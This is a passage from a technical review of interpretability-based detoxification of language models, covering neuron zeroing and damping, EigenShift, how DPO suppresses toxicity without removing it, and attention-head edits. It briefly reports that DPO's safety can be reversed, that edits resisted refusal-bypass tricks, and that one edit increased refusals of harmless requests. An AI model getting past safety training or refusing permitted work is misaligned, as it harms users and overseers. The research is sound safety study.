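Suau and colleagues suspected that zeroing does so much damage because it blocks everything a unit carries. Their second method, DAMP, multiplies each chosen unit's value by a constant α between 0 and 1. On MPT-7B the best setting was α = 0.5, at which the model tolerated dampening of up to about 4,000 experts. With the best combination of α and k, toxicity fell by a factor of 2.3 and perplexity rose by 0.92. Mistral was again the exception, because its best α was 0, which is equivalent to zeroing.

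AurA, the third method, does away with both settings. It damps every unit whose AUROC is above 0.5, by a factor that depends on the AUROC:

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5) = 2(1 − AUROC)

AurA leaves a unit with an AUROC of 0.5 unchanged, halves the value of one at 0.75 and would silence a perfect detector, though no unit was that accurate. The strongest experts had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.9, so their values were multiplied by roughly 0.2 to 0.3. AurA's best result was in Mistral, where toxicity fell by a factor of 2.2 and perplexity rose by 0.72. It did better than zeroing in all five models where zeroing had done little, but worse in Llama 2 and Mistral.

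General damage is unlikely to explain these effects, because when Suau and colleagues applied DAMP to random sets of units in MPT-7B, perplexity rose but toxicity hardly changed. Perplexity measurements also provide evidence that doesn't depend on a toxicity classifier. AurA roughly doubled most models' perplexity on toxic Jigsaw comments, from 168 to 299 in Mistral's case, while perplexity on Wikipedia rose by less than 2 in every model. Toxic comments thus became much less predictable to the edited models, as they should after a successful edit.

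Human raters compared continuations from each model with and without AurA, for 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic prompts per model. On average, they judged the AurA version less toxic in 35% of cases and the original less toxic in 14%, with no difference in the rest. But they also judged the AurA version less coherent in 32% of cases and the original less coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, the AurA version was less coherent in half of all cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia, which had risen by only 2 points, was a poor predictor of how coherent the edited Llama would be on prompts from the web.

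### What Suau and colleagues count as a neuron

Suau and colleagues use the word "neuron" more broadly than Duan and colleagues do. According to an appendix, they searched the outputs of every matrix in the feed-forward layers, but not the attention blocks. In an ungated model such as MPT-7B, the first matrix in each layer produces 16,384 numbers, one for each neuron. The second produces 4,096 numbers, which are the coordinates of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. These coordinates are not neurons in the usual sense, because every neuron in the layer contributes to each of them. They make up a fifth of the 655,360 units searched in MPT-7B and an eighth of the roughly one million in Mistral.

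Setting an output coordinate to zero has the same effect as zeroing that entry in every value vector in the layer. This is a projection, like the one in the toy layer, so the surviving neurons can't restore the entry. The projection is crude because real toxic directions are spread over many coordinates. The published counts of silenced units don't separate output coordinates from neurons, so some of the success in Mistral may come from projection instead of neuron removal.

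In the gated models Mistral and Llama 2, Suau and colleagues treat the two numbers behind each activation, g · x and u · x, as separate units. Zeroing either one silences the neuron. If AurA halves both, a strongly active neuron keeps only a quarter of its activation, so the same damping factors weaken it more than they would in an ungated model.

Damping a neuron's input before the activation function can also make the neuron more active. For example, halving a GELU input from −3 to −1.5 changes the activation from about −0.004 to about −0.10, which is still small but about 25 times as large in magnitude. Setting the input to zero avoids this problem because GELU and SiLU both output zero when their input is zero.

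### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is due to the prompts. Suau and colleagues scored toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, and their edits worked much better on the non-toxic ones. For toxic prompts, zeroing changed GPT2-XL's score only from 0.751 to 0.746, and Falcon-40B's from 0.746 to 0.748. Duan and colleagues used only the challenge prompts. Their 15% reduction in GPT-2 Medium is, if anything, a little better than Suau and colleagues' result for the larger GPT2-XL.

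It is still unclear why zeroing helped Mistral and Llama 2 even on toxic prompts, where their scores fell from 0.738 to 0.341 and from 0.746 to 0.466. They are the only gated models of the seven, and Suau and colleagues suggest that gating may be the reason. But Qwen3-0.6B is also gated, and zeroing its 500 most toxic neurons had little effect when Duan and colleagues tried it.

The teams' different methods of choosing neurons could explain this. The sign of a gated neuron's value vector is arbitrary, so Duan and colleagues' ranking should miss about half of the neurons it is meant to find. The sign of the gate vector g matters, however, because SiLU passes large positive inputs and nearly blocks large negative ones. A neuron that opens on toxic text therefore has a high AUROC at its gate, whichever way its value vector points, so Suau and colleagues' ranking can find it, while Duan and colleagues'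 ranking may miss it. This explanation is only a plausible guess for now. Repeating the 500-neuron test on Qwen3 with neurons ranked by their gates would test it.

The number of silenced units is a less likely cause. Duan and colleagues silenced 500 neurons, about 0.5% of those in GPT-2 Medium, whereas zeroing began to backfire in MPT-7B at 2,000 units, or 0.3% of that model's total. The smaller models may have different limits, though.

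The absolute figures can depend heavily on the scorer. When Suau and colleagues ran eight classifiers on the same texts, the share labeled toxic ranged from 6% to 88%. They chose one trained on Jigsaw's comments because it agreed best with Perspective, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Detoxify also learned from Jigsaw's comments, so the scorers are probably too similar to explain why one study found a reduction of 9% and the other 73%. The studies differ more in the measures they built on the scores, since Duan and colleagues averaged one score per prompt, while Suau and colleagues counted any toxic continuation among 25.

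### Detecting toxicity and generating it

A neuron's effect on toxic output depends on the product of its activation and its value vector's toxic component when the model is about to write a slur. Neither ranking measures this product. A neuron's key, or its gate, determines what activates it, and its value vector determines what it promotes. A neuron might activate strongly on an insult and then promote "offended" or a closing quotation mark. Silencing it would make the model worse at following a quarrel without preventing the next insult. Another neuron might have a value vector that promotes swear words but almost never activate.

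The same neuron can both detect toxic text and help produce it. As a language model processes a toxic comment, it also predicts each next word, so a neuron that helps produce a slur will often respond to toxic text. This may be why suppressing the expert neurons identified by Suau and colleagues reduces toxic output as well as it does.

In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) argue that such methods confuse the two roles and damage the model by silencing its detectors. They first report that only 19% of the neurons they tested in Llama-3.1 had an AUROC above 0.5, and only 7% were above 0.55. They conclude that most so-called experts do barely better than chance. This is a strong objection to zeroing every unit above 0.5, but it matters less for AurA, which keeps 96% of the value of a unit with an AUROC of 0.52.

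The low percentages are odd, because pure noise would put about half of all neurons above 0.5. Something seems to lower the scores of most neurons, possibly the length of the comments. A neuron's highest value tends to be greater over a long comment than over a short one, so if the non-toxic comments were longer, most neurons would reach higher values on them, which would lower their scores.

Shaik and colleagues ran their own test of zeroing experts in Llama 2. Toxicity fell from 11% to zero, but perplexity rose from 6 to about 43,500, and the sample output is a string of broken words and stray symbols. This looks like what happened when Suau and colleagues zeroed every expert without tuning k, so it doesn't contradict their tuned results. AurA also did worse in the rerun. It raised Llama 2's perplexity to 19.3, compared with the 8.0 Suau and colleagues had reported, so the two teams' figures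 for the same method are evidently not interchangeable.

Shaik and colleagues' own method, EigenShift, leaves the neurons alone and edits the final matrix W, which turns the last residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the residual stream, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the strength with which each direction affects the token scores. The researchers let the model generate text, used a classifier to find toxic tokens, and collected the residual stream just before each one. They did the same for non-toxic tokens. For each direction vᵢ they then computed

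Δᵢ = average of vᵢ · h before toxic tokens − average of vᵢ · h before non-toxic tokens

where h is the residual stream. Finally, they multiplied the strengths of the directions with the largest Δᵢ by a factor below one. The selection is aimed at generation, because it uses the moments when the model itself is about to produce a toxic word. And since the edit comes after the last layer, everything the model computes internally about a given text stays the same.

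In Llama 2, EigenShift lowered the toxicity rate from 11.1% to 4.7%, a drop of 58%, and raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.8. In GPT2-XL, the rate fell only from 8.8% to 8.0%. The Llama 2 drop probably overstates the effect, judging by results at other settings. Reducing five of the 4,096 directions by a tenth gave a rate of 9.3%, and removing 410 of them completely gave 9.2%. The first edit is so small that it can hardly have removed a sixth of the model's toxicity, so the unedited model's rate was probably higher for some other reason, such as random sampling.

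The best setting roughly halves toxicity from 9.3%, but it removes 1,024 directions, a quarter of the total. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few directions in the final matrix are responsible for toxic words. The result may only mean that the singular directions of W, which depend on the whole vocabulary, are poorly suited to isolating slurs.

### Where the useful targets are

The same distinction applies to studies that locate toxicity by layer. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, compared activations on toxic and neutral prompts in five language models and traced toxicity disproportionately to early feed-forward layers, with differences between architectures. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, gave six models pairs of nearly identical harmful and harmless instructions. During the harmful run, they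 replaced one component's output with its output from the harmless run and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved towards the harmless case. Replacing the output of late feed-forward layers had the strongest effect, while replacing the output of most attention blocks had almost none.

These findings may be compatible if early layers detect harmful words in the prompt and late layers produce the response, which is how Ganguli and Moraffah interpret their results. Comparing toxic with neutral prompts would then identify the early layers. But Beniwal and Singh also reduced toxicity by scaling down the components they had located, or by making small changes to those components' weights. This suggests that the early components affect the response as well as detect harmful words. After using two safety evaluators, they also warn that relying on one systematically underestimates toxicity,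 which is a problem for most of the experiments above.

Ganguli and Moraffah's most fine-grained test replaced one "neuron" at a time, though their "neurons" are small blocks of a layer's output coordinates. The effects were around 0.0001, with no significant peak in most models, whereas replacing whole late layers had clear effects. These results fit better with many neurons controlling harmful output, since the blocks' tiny effects could add up to a clear effect for the layer. Ganguli and Moraffah instead conclude that a very sparse set of neurons controls it.

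Still, an edit can be tiny and work well if the selection is good. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed individual weights instead of neurons, and their goal was to stop models from complying with harmful requests. They estimated how much each weight w supports a harmful response by

I(w) = w × ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's loss on that response, a measure of how unlikely the model finds it. A negative score means that deleting the weight should make the response less likely. They set the most negative weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights, about as many as three to seven neurons contain, though scattered through the network.

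Compliance with harmful requests dropped sharply, even when the researchers used tricks that normally get past a model's refusals. The edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, so the ability to detect harmful content was separable from the ability to generate it. The edit had side effects. The models refused harmless requests more often, and when the researchers blocked refusals, the answers to harmful requests were often incoherent. Editing a random set of weights of similar size, or the weights next in the ranking, did not have the same effect.

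*Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) gives another example of how much selection matters, this time for false statements. Two rules for choosing weights picked sets that had at most 4% of their combined weights in common. One rule produced honest answers 13.6 percentage points more often than the other.

Orgad and colleagues' result counts against a general version of the reconstruction argument. By the algebra alone, the billions of remaining weights should be able to reproduce what the deleted ones did, but on the prompts tested they mostly didn't. The result may not carry over to swearing in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, because complying with a dangerous request is a different behaviour and neither model has had safety training. The separation was much clearer in models with safety training than in their counterparts without it. In a series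 of checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, Orgad and colleagues could impair harmful generation, beyond just increasing refusals, only from the DPO stage onwards.

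## What preference training changes instead of toxic neurons

Preference training lowers toxicity much further than silencing neurons usually does. When Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO, its toxicity score on the challenge prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Comparing a model before and after DPO can therefore show what a more effective method changes and how much of that change is in the toxic neurons.

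### How DPO leaves toxic vectors in place

Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of preferred and rejected texts by having GPT-2 continue Wikipedia sentences. The preferred text was GPT-2's own most likely continuation. To get the rejected text, they used their toxicity probe to steer GPT-2 towards abuse. Training then minimises

L = −log σ(β [log(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋))])

Here y₊ is the preferred text and y₋ the rejected one, p is the probability that the model being trained gives to a text, and p₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss reacts. At the start both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the preferred text becomes twice as likely and the rejected text half as likely, the bracket rises to log 4. With β = 0.1, the loss then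 falls to 0.63. Any change to the weights that shifts the probabilities in this way lowers the loss, so the toxic vectors don't have to disappear.

Preference training didn't remove the toxic neurons from GPT-2. Lee and colleagues compared all the model's weights before and after training, including the toxic value vectors and their keys, and found cosine similarities above 0.99 throughout. But the toxic neurons had lower activations on the challenge prompts after training, because the residual stream reaching them had shifted by a similar offset across prompts and matched their keys less well.

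The offset came from thousands of tiny changes in earlier layers. Most value vectors in those layers had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. Lee and colleagues explain that most GPT-2 neurons have small negative activations, and multiplying a change by a negative number reverses it, so the changes still added up to the offset. They suspect the changes are so small and widespread because training penalises departures from the original model.

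*MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering language models, also gives a mathematical reason to expect a roughly uniform offset. For a single next token, the difference in log-probability between a preferred and a rejected token is h · (e₊ − e₋), where h is the final residual stream and e₊ and e₋ are the stored vectors of the two tokens. Moving h along e₊ − e₋ increases this difference fastest, whatever the prompt, so DPO approximately adds a fixed vector. This holds for one pair of tokens, but real training data contain many pairs and so mix many directions.

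Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the capability for toxic output instead of removing it, and they restored the toxicity. Their sample outputs fit this conclusion. After DPO, the most likely next word for the prompt "Holy" changed from a swear word to "cow", but the swear word stayed among the top five. The other two prompts they show followed the same pattern.

### How much the toxic neurons account for

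A drop in the toxic neurons' activations doesn't prove that the drop caused the improvement. Yang and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) tested this in GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model with DPO and then used activation patching, which means copying selected activations from one model into another. In the model without DPO training, they set the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO and left everything else unchanged.

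| Model | Unedited | 256 neurons patched | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

For GPT-2, the patch lowered the toxicity score by 0.080 (from 0.545 to 0.465) and DPO lowered it by 0.335 (from 0.545 to 0.210), so the patch achieved 23.9% of DPO's reduction. The Mistral share is slightly uncertain, because an appendix to Yang and colleagues' preprint lists the score after DPO as 0.221, which would make the share 18%.

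The percentages are shares of DPO's effect, not of the model's toxicity. GPT-2's drop of 0.080 is only 15% of its unedited toxicity score, about the same reduction that Duan and colleagues achieved by zeroing 500 neurons. DPO itself leaves GPT-2 with a score of 0.210, well over a third of the original. The experiment can't show which components produce the remaining toxicity.

Even so, the toxic neurons contribute far more than the average neuron. The 256 neurons make up 0.26% of GPT-2's neurons and 0.06% of Llama's, but their share of the effect is about 90 times as large in GPT-2 and 55 times as large in Llama. Lee and colleagues correctly identified these neurons as part of how DPO works but mistakenly treated them as the main route.

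The shares for Llama, Gemma and Mistral may be too low, because in gated models a ranking by highest cosine should miss about half of the relevant neurons. GPT-2, the only ungated model of the four, has the highest share. Repeating the test with the 256 highest absolute cosines would show how much the ranking method affects the shares.

The patch also uses average activations, which may hide brief spikes just before a swear word, so the estimated share could be too high or too low.

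Yang and colleagues also patched only the neurons whose ten top tokens included a recognisably toxic word. In GPT-2, 59 such neurons accounted for 19.7% of DPO's effect, which was most of what patching all 256 had achieved. In Mistral, 14 such neurons accounted for 0.6%, against 16.5% for all 256. Most of the patch's effect in Mistral must therefore come from neurons with no obviously toxic word among their top tokens.

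Earlier versions of the study gave different figures. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, put the toxic neurons' share of the reduction at 4.9%. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, another workshop paper from the same year, put it at 31.8%. Both figures come from projection, which measures how much less each neuron pushed the residual stream along the probe direction after DPO. The final version instead measures how toxic the generated text is. The two measures can differ widely because the size of the drop in a neuron's push doesn't determine whether the model chooses a different word.

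That doesn't explain why the two workshop papers differ from each other. They may have counted different neurons as toxic or divided by different totals. For example, if all the neurons with a falling push reduce it by 100 units, including 5 from the toxic neurons, and the remaining neurons increase it by 84, then the toxic neurons supply 5% of the gross reduction but 31% of the net reduction of 16. These numbers are invented, but large opposing changes like these do occur in DPO.

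### Four groups of neurons

After DPO, between 52% and 58% of the neurons in each model pushed less towards toxicity than before, and the rest pushed more. The overall improvement is the total decrease minus the total increase, both of which are much larger than the improvement. Yang and colleagues grouped the neurons that pushed less according to the direction of their value vector and the sign of their activation before DPO.

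| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Push before DPO | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Positive | Towards toxicity | Falls |
| Toxic | Negative | Away from toxicity | Falls further below zero |
| Anti-toxic | Positive | Away from toxicity | Rises |
| Anti-toxic | Negative | Towards toxicity | Rises towards zero |

"Toxic" and "anti-toxic" here mean only that the vector has a positive or a negative component along the probe, however small. Most of these vectors are not recognisably toxic, but the most strongly anti-toxic ones often are once their sign is reversed. For example, neuron 14671 in layer 25 of Llama promotes swear words when its activation is negative. In GPT-2, the reversed vector of neuron 1307 in layer 11 promotes "darn", "kidding" and "freaking".

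In Llama, Gemma and Mistral, each group contains 20% to 30% of the neurons that pushed less toward toxicity. In GPT-2, where negative activations are much more common, 51% of these neurons (about 29,000) have an anti-toxic vector and a negative activation.

Yang and colleagues then patched the groups one after another. The table gives the toxicity scores after they patched the two groups that originally pushed towards toxicity, and after they patched all four.

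| Model | After DPO | Two groups patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.465 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.307 | 0.138 |

Patching all four groups of neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as much in Llama and Gemma. Yang and colleagues attribute the better scores to leaving out the neurons whose push towards toxicity grew under DPO. When they patched only those neurons, toxicity rose in every model, reaching 0.853 in GPT-2.

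But this success is partly a result of how the neurons were selected. If training had shifted every activation at random, about half of the neurons would still have ended up pushing less towards toxicity, and copying only their changes would still have lowered the score. The selection also explains the orderly pattern in the last column of the first table, because the value vectors barely changed, so a neuron with a toxic vector could push less towards toxicity only if its activation fell.

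An appendix by Yang and colleagues suggests that the shifts are close to random. The correlation between a neuron's alignment with the probe and the change in its activation was at most 0.004 in all four models. A correlation that small can still matter, because a slight bias adds up across 98,304 neurons. But it is far smaller than we would expect if DPO worked by selectively reducing the activation of toxic neurons.

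The neurons in the two groups were already pushing towards toxicity before DPO, so patching them mainly weakens contributions that existed in the original model. This reproduces 98% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 62% in Gemma and 63% in Mistral. In GPT-2, the 256 most toxic neurons reproduce only 24%, so weakly aligned neurons seem to account for much of the toxicity that DPO removes. The shares for the two groups are probably overestimates, since the patch leaves out similar neurons whose push towards toxicity grew.

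In Llama, the two groups reproduce only 12%. Most of the improvement appears once Yang and colleagues also patch neurons that already pushed away from toxicity before DPO and push harder after it. Those neurons can evidently counteract toxicity, but this isn't evidence that they ever contributed to it. The reconstruction argument therefore has fairly good support in GPT-2 and very little in Llama. Neither case shows what deleting toxic vectors would do, because DPO leaves them all in the model.

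The effects of separate patches also aren't additive. In Mistral, the roughly 70,000 neurons with a toxic vector and a positive activation reproduced less than 2% of DPO's effect on their own, while the 256 neurons closest to the probe reproduced 16.5%. A group's effect depends on what else is patched with it, so these percentages aren't shares of a fixed total.

Sorting by a single probe also ignores that a value vector can be toxic along one axis and anti-toxic along another, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons in GPT-2 pushed less along at least one of the three toxic axes and more along another, about as many as random changes would give. The four groups therefore describe movement along one summary direction, and they could look quite different with another probe. Duan and colleagues also found several distinct toxic directions in GPT-2.

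### Shifting half the neurons by 1%

Patching requires a DPO-trained model to copy from. Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO without one by changing the activations directly. They selected a fraction of the neurons in each of the four sign combinations, preferring those most closely aligned with the probe, and moved each activation by 1% of its size. They lowered activations on toxic vectors and raised those on anti-toxic vectors, so every edited neuron pushed slightly less towards toxicity or slightly more away from it. Editing 55% of the neurons gave the best compromise.

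| Model | Toxicity: DPO | Toxicity: edit | Perplexity: unedited | Perplexity: DPO | Perplexity: edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 7.0 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 100 | 172 | 96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 5.9 |

The edit reduced toxicity as much as DPO in Llama and more than DPO in the other three models, with almost no rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text. But it lowered F1, which measures how many words the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences share with the original text. F1 fell by 5% in GPT-2 and 13% in Llama, with Gemma and Mistral in between, whereas DPO left it nearly unchanged. Editing 80% of the neurons brought toxicity down to 0.038 in Mistral and 0.045 in Llama, but F1 fell further.

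Changing many neurons by 1% can have a large effect if the changes all push in the same direction. Suppose every neuron in GPT-2 pushes along the toxic direction with the same strength c but a random sign. Most of the pushes cancel, so the total over 98,304 neurons is typically around 314c, which is c times the square root of the number of neurons. The edit moves about 54,000 neurons by 0.01c each, all in the same direction, so the combined change is 540c, more than the original total. Real neurons differ greatly in strength, so these figures are only a rough guide.

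The edit could lower toxicity even if the edited neurons had not caused it. Almost every value vector has some component along the probe, so editing almost any large set of neurons together could push the residual stream away from the probe's direction. The neurons' components in other directions would mostly cancel, so the effect would resemble subtracting the toxic direction from the stream in every layer.

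Yang and colleagues also tried editing the 55% of neurons with the smallest activations, regardless of how closely they aligned with the probe. Toxicity fell to between 0.111 and 0.330, depending on the model. In GPT-2 this worked better than choosing neurons by alignment, which is puzzling because 1% of a very small activation is a very small change. The exact choice of neurons seems to matter less than moving them all in a consistent direction.

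Even the probe is not entirely necessary. Yang and colleagues replaced it with the difference between the average stored vectors of five swear words and of five friendly words, such as "thanks" and "welcome". Editing 60% of the neurons this way worked better than DPO in Gemma and Mistral and slightly worse in GPT-2 and Llama.

### Choosing neurons by how much they change

A different way to find the neurons that matter is to ignore the toxic direction and look for the largest changes. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this for safety training in general, using Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They ranked every neuron by the typical difference between its activations before and after DPO:

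change score = √(average of (m_before − m_after)²)

Then they generated answers with the model from before DPO, while replacing the activations of its top 20,000 neurons with those of the DPO-trained model at every token. These neurons made up 3% to 6% of the total, and replacing their activations recovered over 90% of DPO's safety improvement. In Llama 2, for instance, the score on a test of harmful answers, where lower is safer, fell from −2.4 to −12.0, compared with −11.8 for DPO itself. Replacing the activations of 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect.

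So DPO's effect may be more concentrated than Yang and colleagues' results suggest, though still spread over far more neurons than the 256 closest to a toxicity probe. The two sets of experiments aren't strictly comparable. Chen and colleagues studied harmful answers of all kinds, and their version of DPO could only rescale the activations of feed-forward neurons, so the whole effect had to start there. Copying activations token by token also preserves brief bursts that an average would hide. The failure of the random sets doesn't rule out small contributions from many other neurons, because a random 5% of neurons would reproduce only about 5% of an evenly spread effect, which would be hard to detect.

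The neurons that Chen and colleagues found would not have stood out in a search for toxic vectors. Of the ten they list for Llama 2, some promote words for food, others promote conjunctions or closing brackets, and none has an obvious link to safety. Chen and colleagues suggest that general safety training relies on more complex mechanisms than avoiding toxic words. A list of promoted tokens shows only a neuron's direct effect on the next word, and these neurons may matter mainly through how later layers use their output.

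## Toxicity from attention heads, and compensation by later layers

Toxicity could survive the deletion of toxic neurons even if the remaining value vectors never combined into anything offensive. Attention heads may add some of the toxic content, and editing feed-forward neurons doesn't remove those heads. Later layers may also change their output after the deletion and make up for part of what was removed.

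### How a head carries toxic content forward

A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so anything that moves from one token to another has to go through an attention head. For token i, a head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

to the residual stream, as Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, set out. Here xⱼ is the stream of token j, and the sum runs over token i and all the tokens before it. The weights Aᵢⱼ add up to one and determine how much the head takes from each token. Training fixes the matrices W_V and W_O, which determine what the head extracts.

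A head's output depends on the content of earlier tokens, unlike a neuron's value vector, which is fixed. In GPT-2 Medium, though, that output always lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of the model's 1,024 dimensions. Suppose a prompt contains an insult, and the head's matrices turn the insult's vector into a push of 4 towards slurs. If the head gives that token a weight of 0.7, it adds a push of 2.8 to the current token. Silencing toxic neurons might shrink this push a little, because earlier feed-forward layers also add to the insult's vector, but the insult stays in the prompt. Many of the challenge prompts contain abuse that heads can copy in this way.

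In an early test of this route, Leong and colleagues edited the heads of GPT-2 Large. At each step they ran the prompt once with a prefix announcing toxic text and once with a prefix announcing polite text. For every head they took the difference

Δv = v(toxic prefix) − v(polite prefix)

where v is the head's weighted sum before multiplication by W_O. They then ran the plain prompt and subtracted a multiple of Δv from each head's v. The multiple was larger for heads on which the prefix had a large effect.

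The share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 38.2% to 17.5%. For toxic prompts, it fell from 84.2% to 62.5%, a much larger drop than Suau and colleagues got by zeroing expert units in GPT2-XL. Perplexity rose from 11.3 to 13.1 on non-toxic prompts and from 11.9 to 13.8 on toxic ones. These figures measure how well GPT2-XL predicted the generated text, so they aren't comparable with perplexity on Wikipedia.

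Most of the benefit came from the middle and upper layers. Leaving out the edit in the lowest 16 of the 36 layers made little difference. For the prompt "Put your hand in my face and I'm going to", 14 violent or abusive verbs had a combined probability of over 20% as the next word in the unedited model. With the edit, their combined probability was close to zero from about layer 16 onwards.

The experiment shows that changing attention heads' outputs can control toxicity. It is weaker evidence about how much the heads normally contribute to toxicity, because the edit adjusted all 720 heads at once and acted somewhat like a strong instruction to be polite. The edit also changed the input to every later feed-forward layer, so some of the improvement may have come from neurons in those layers.

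### Silencing or inverting a few heads

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues later selected individual heads in Mistral-7B and compared them with random ones (*Head Pursuit*, 2025). They collected toxic words from the model's responses and ranked its 1,024 heads by how well combinations of those words' stored vectors could reproduce each head's output. They then inverted the sign of the top heads' output and counted toxic responses to two sets of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts and test cases designed to provoke abuse. The table gives each count divided by the unedited model's count. The figures for random heads are medians over ten sets of heads from the same layers.

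| Heads inverted | Web prompts: selected | Web prompts: random | Engineered prompts: selected | Engineered prompts: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Inverting 32 heads, about 3% of the total, removed a third of the toxic responses to web prompts and half of those to engineered prompts. Toxic words that Basile and colleagues had not used to select the heads also became rarer. Inverting random heads had little effect or made things worse, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the reduction.

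However, inversion overstates how much these heads normally contribute. Zeroing a head that adds a vector h removes h, but inverting it replaces h with −h, which is twice as large a change. Some of the improvement may come from heads that now suppress slurs.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, tried zeroing attention heads. They first passed each head's output on 200 toxic prompts through a "lens", a small trained function that turns an internal vector into a list of likely tokens, and counted the toxic words in the lists. Five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B accounted for 35% of these words, while the top five of 5,120 heads in Llama-3.3-70B accounted for only 10%. They then zeroed the top 15 heads in each model. As an alternative, they subtracted a multiple λ of a toxic direction from the attention output in the layers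 containing those heads.

| Edit | Llama 8B: toxicity | Llama 8B: perplexity | Llama 70B: toxicity | Llama 70B: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.66 | – | 3.56 |
| Zero the top 15 heads | −16.7% | 9.88 | −4.1% | 3.58 |
| Zero 15 random heads | +4.2% | 9.74 | −0.5% | 3.57 |
| Subtract, λ = 0.1 | −11.0% | 9.98 | −1.7% | 3.58 |
| Subtract, λ = 0.3 | −17.6% | 11.8 | +3.2% | 3.71 |

Pettyjohn and colleagues regard the 70B result as null because they scored only 40 prompts for that model and the differences are small. They suggest that the model's toxic signal is spread over too many heads for such an edit to work. Fifteen heads are 0.3% of the heads in the larger model, against 1.5% in the smaller one, so we would expect a weaker effect anyway.

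Even the 8B result depends on which trained lens is used to choose the heads. When Pettyjohn and colleagues chose the 15 heads with either of two other trained lenses, zeroing those heads changed toxicity by less than 1%, although all three lenses ranked the same head first. Each figure comes from a single run, and differences of a few points are within the noise.

Subtracting a toxic direction outside the attention heads worked better. With perplexity allowed to rise by up to 10%, subtracting it from the output of feed-forward layers removed 34% of the 8B model's toxicity, about three times as much as subtracting it at the heads. Yet of all the places examined with the lens, these feed-forward outputs had shown the fewest toxic words. This could be because many feed-forward neurons each contribute too little for a lens to detect. But subtraction can offset toxic content from any source,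 so the best place to subtract isn't necessarily where the content originated. In GPT-2, the best place was the input to the attention layers, where subtraction had almost no effect in the 8B model.

A more elaborate method of choosing heads has brought only a modest gain. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, ranked heads by an estimate of

P(toxic if the head's signal is present, and not toxic if it is absent)

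A high value would mean that the signal is necessary and sufficient for toxicity. Nobody can observe the same text with and without the signal, so Wang and colleagues estimated a lower bound from ordinary runs. They fitted a linear model that uses the head's output to predict whether a text is toxic, adjusting for context that all the heads share. They then steered the top heads away from toxicity, which reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than the comparison methods did. The ranking may place heads that detect toxic text above heads that help generate it, the same weakness that Shaik and colleagues saw in methods that select expert neurons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking doesn't fully identify causes inside the model.

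These experiments make it likely that some toxicity reaches the output through attention, especially when the prompt is abusive, but they don't show that most of it does. Ganguli and Moraffah found that replacing the output of most attention blocks hardly affected harmful responses, though they studied harmful instructions rather than swearing. Yang and colleagues matched or beat DPO in most of their models by changing only feed-forward activations. Their result doesn't rule out a large contribution from attention, because feed-forward neurons can cancel what attention heads have added.

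### Measuring compensation

Researchers use the term self-repair for when later components offset part of the effect of an ablation. The main studies of self-repair tested factual recall, the prediction of ordinary text, and true-or-false judgements, and none measured toxicity. They can therefore show how language models tend to respond to an ablation, but not how much of a model's toxicity survives because of self-repair.

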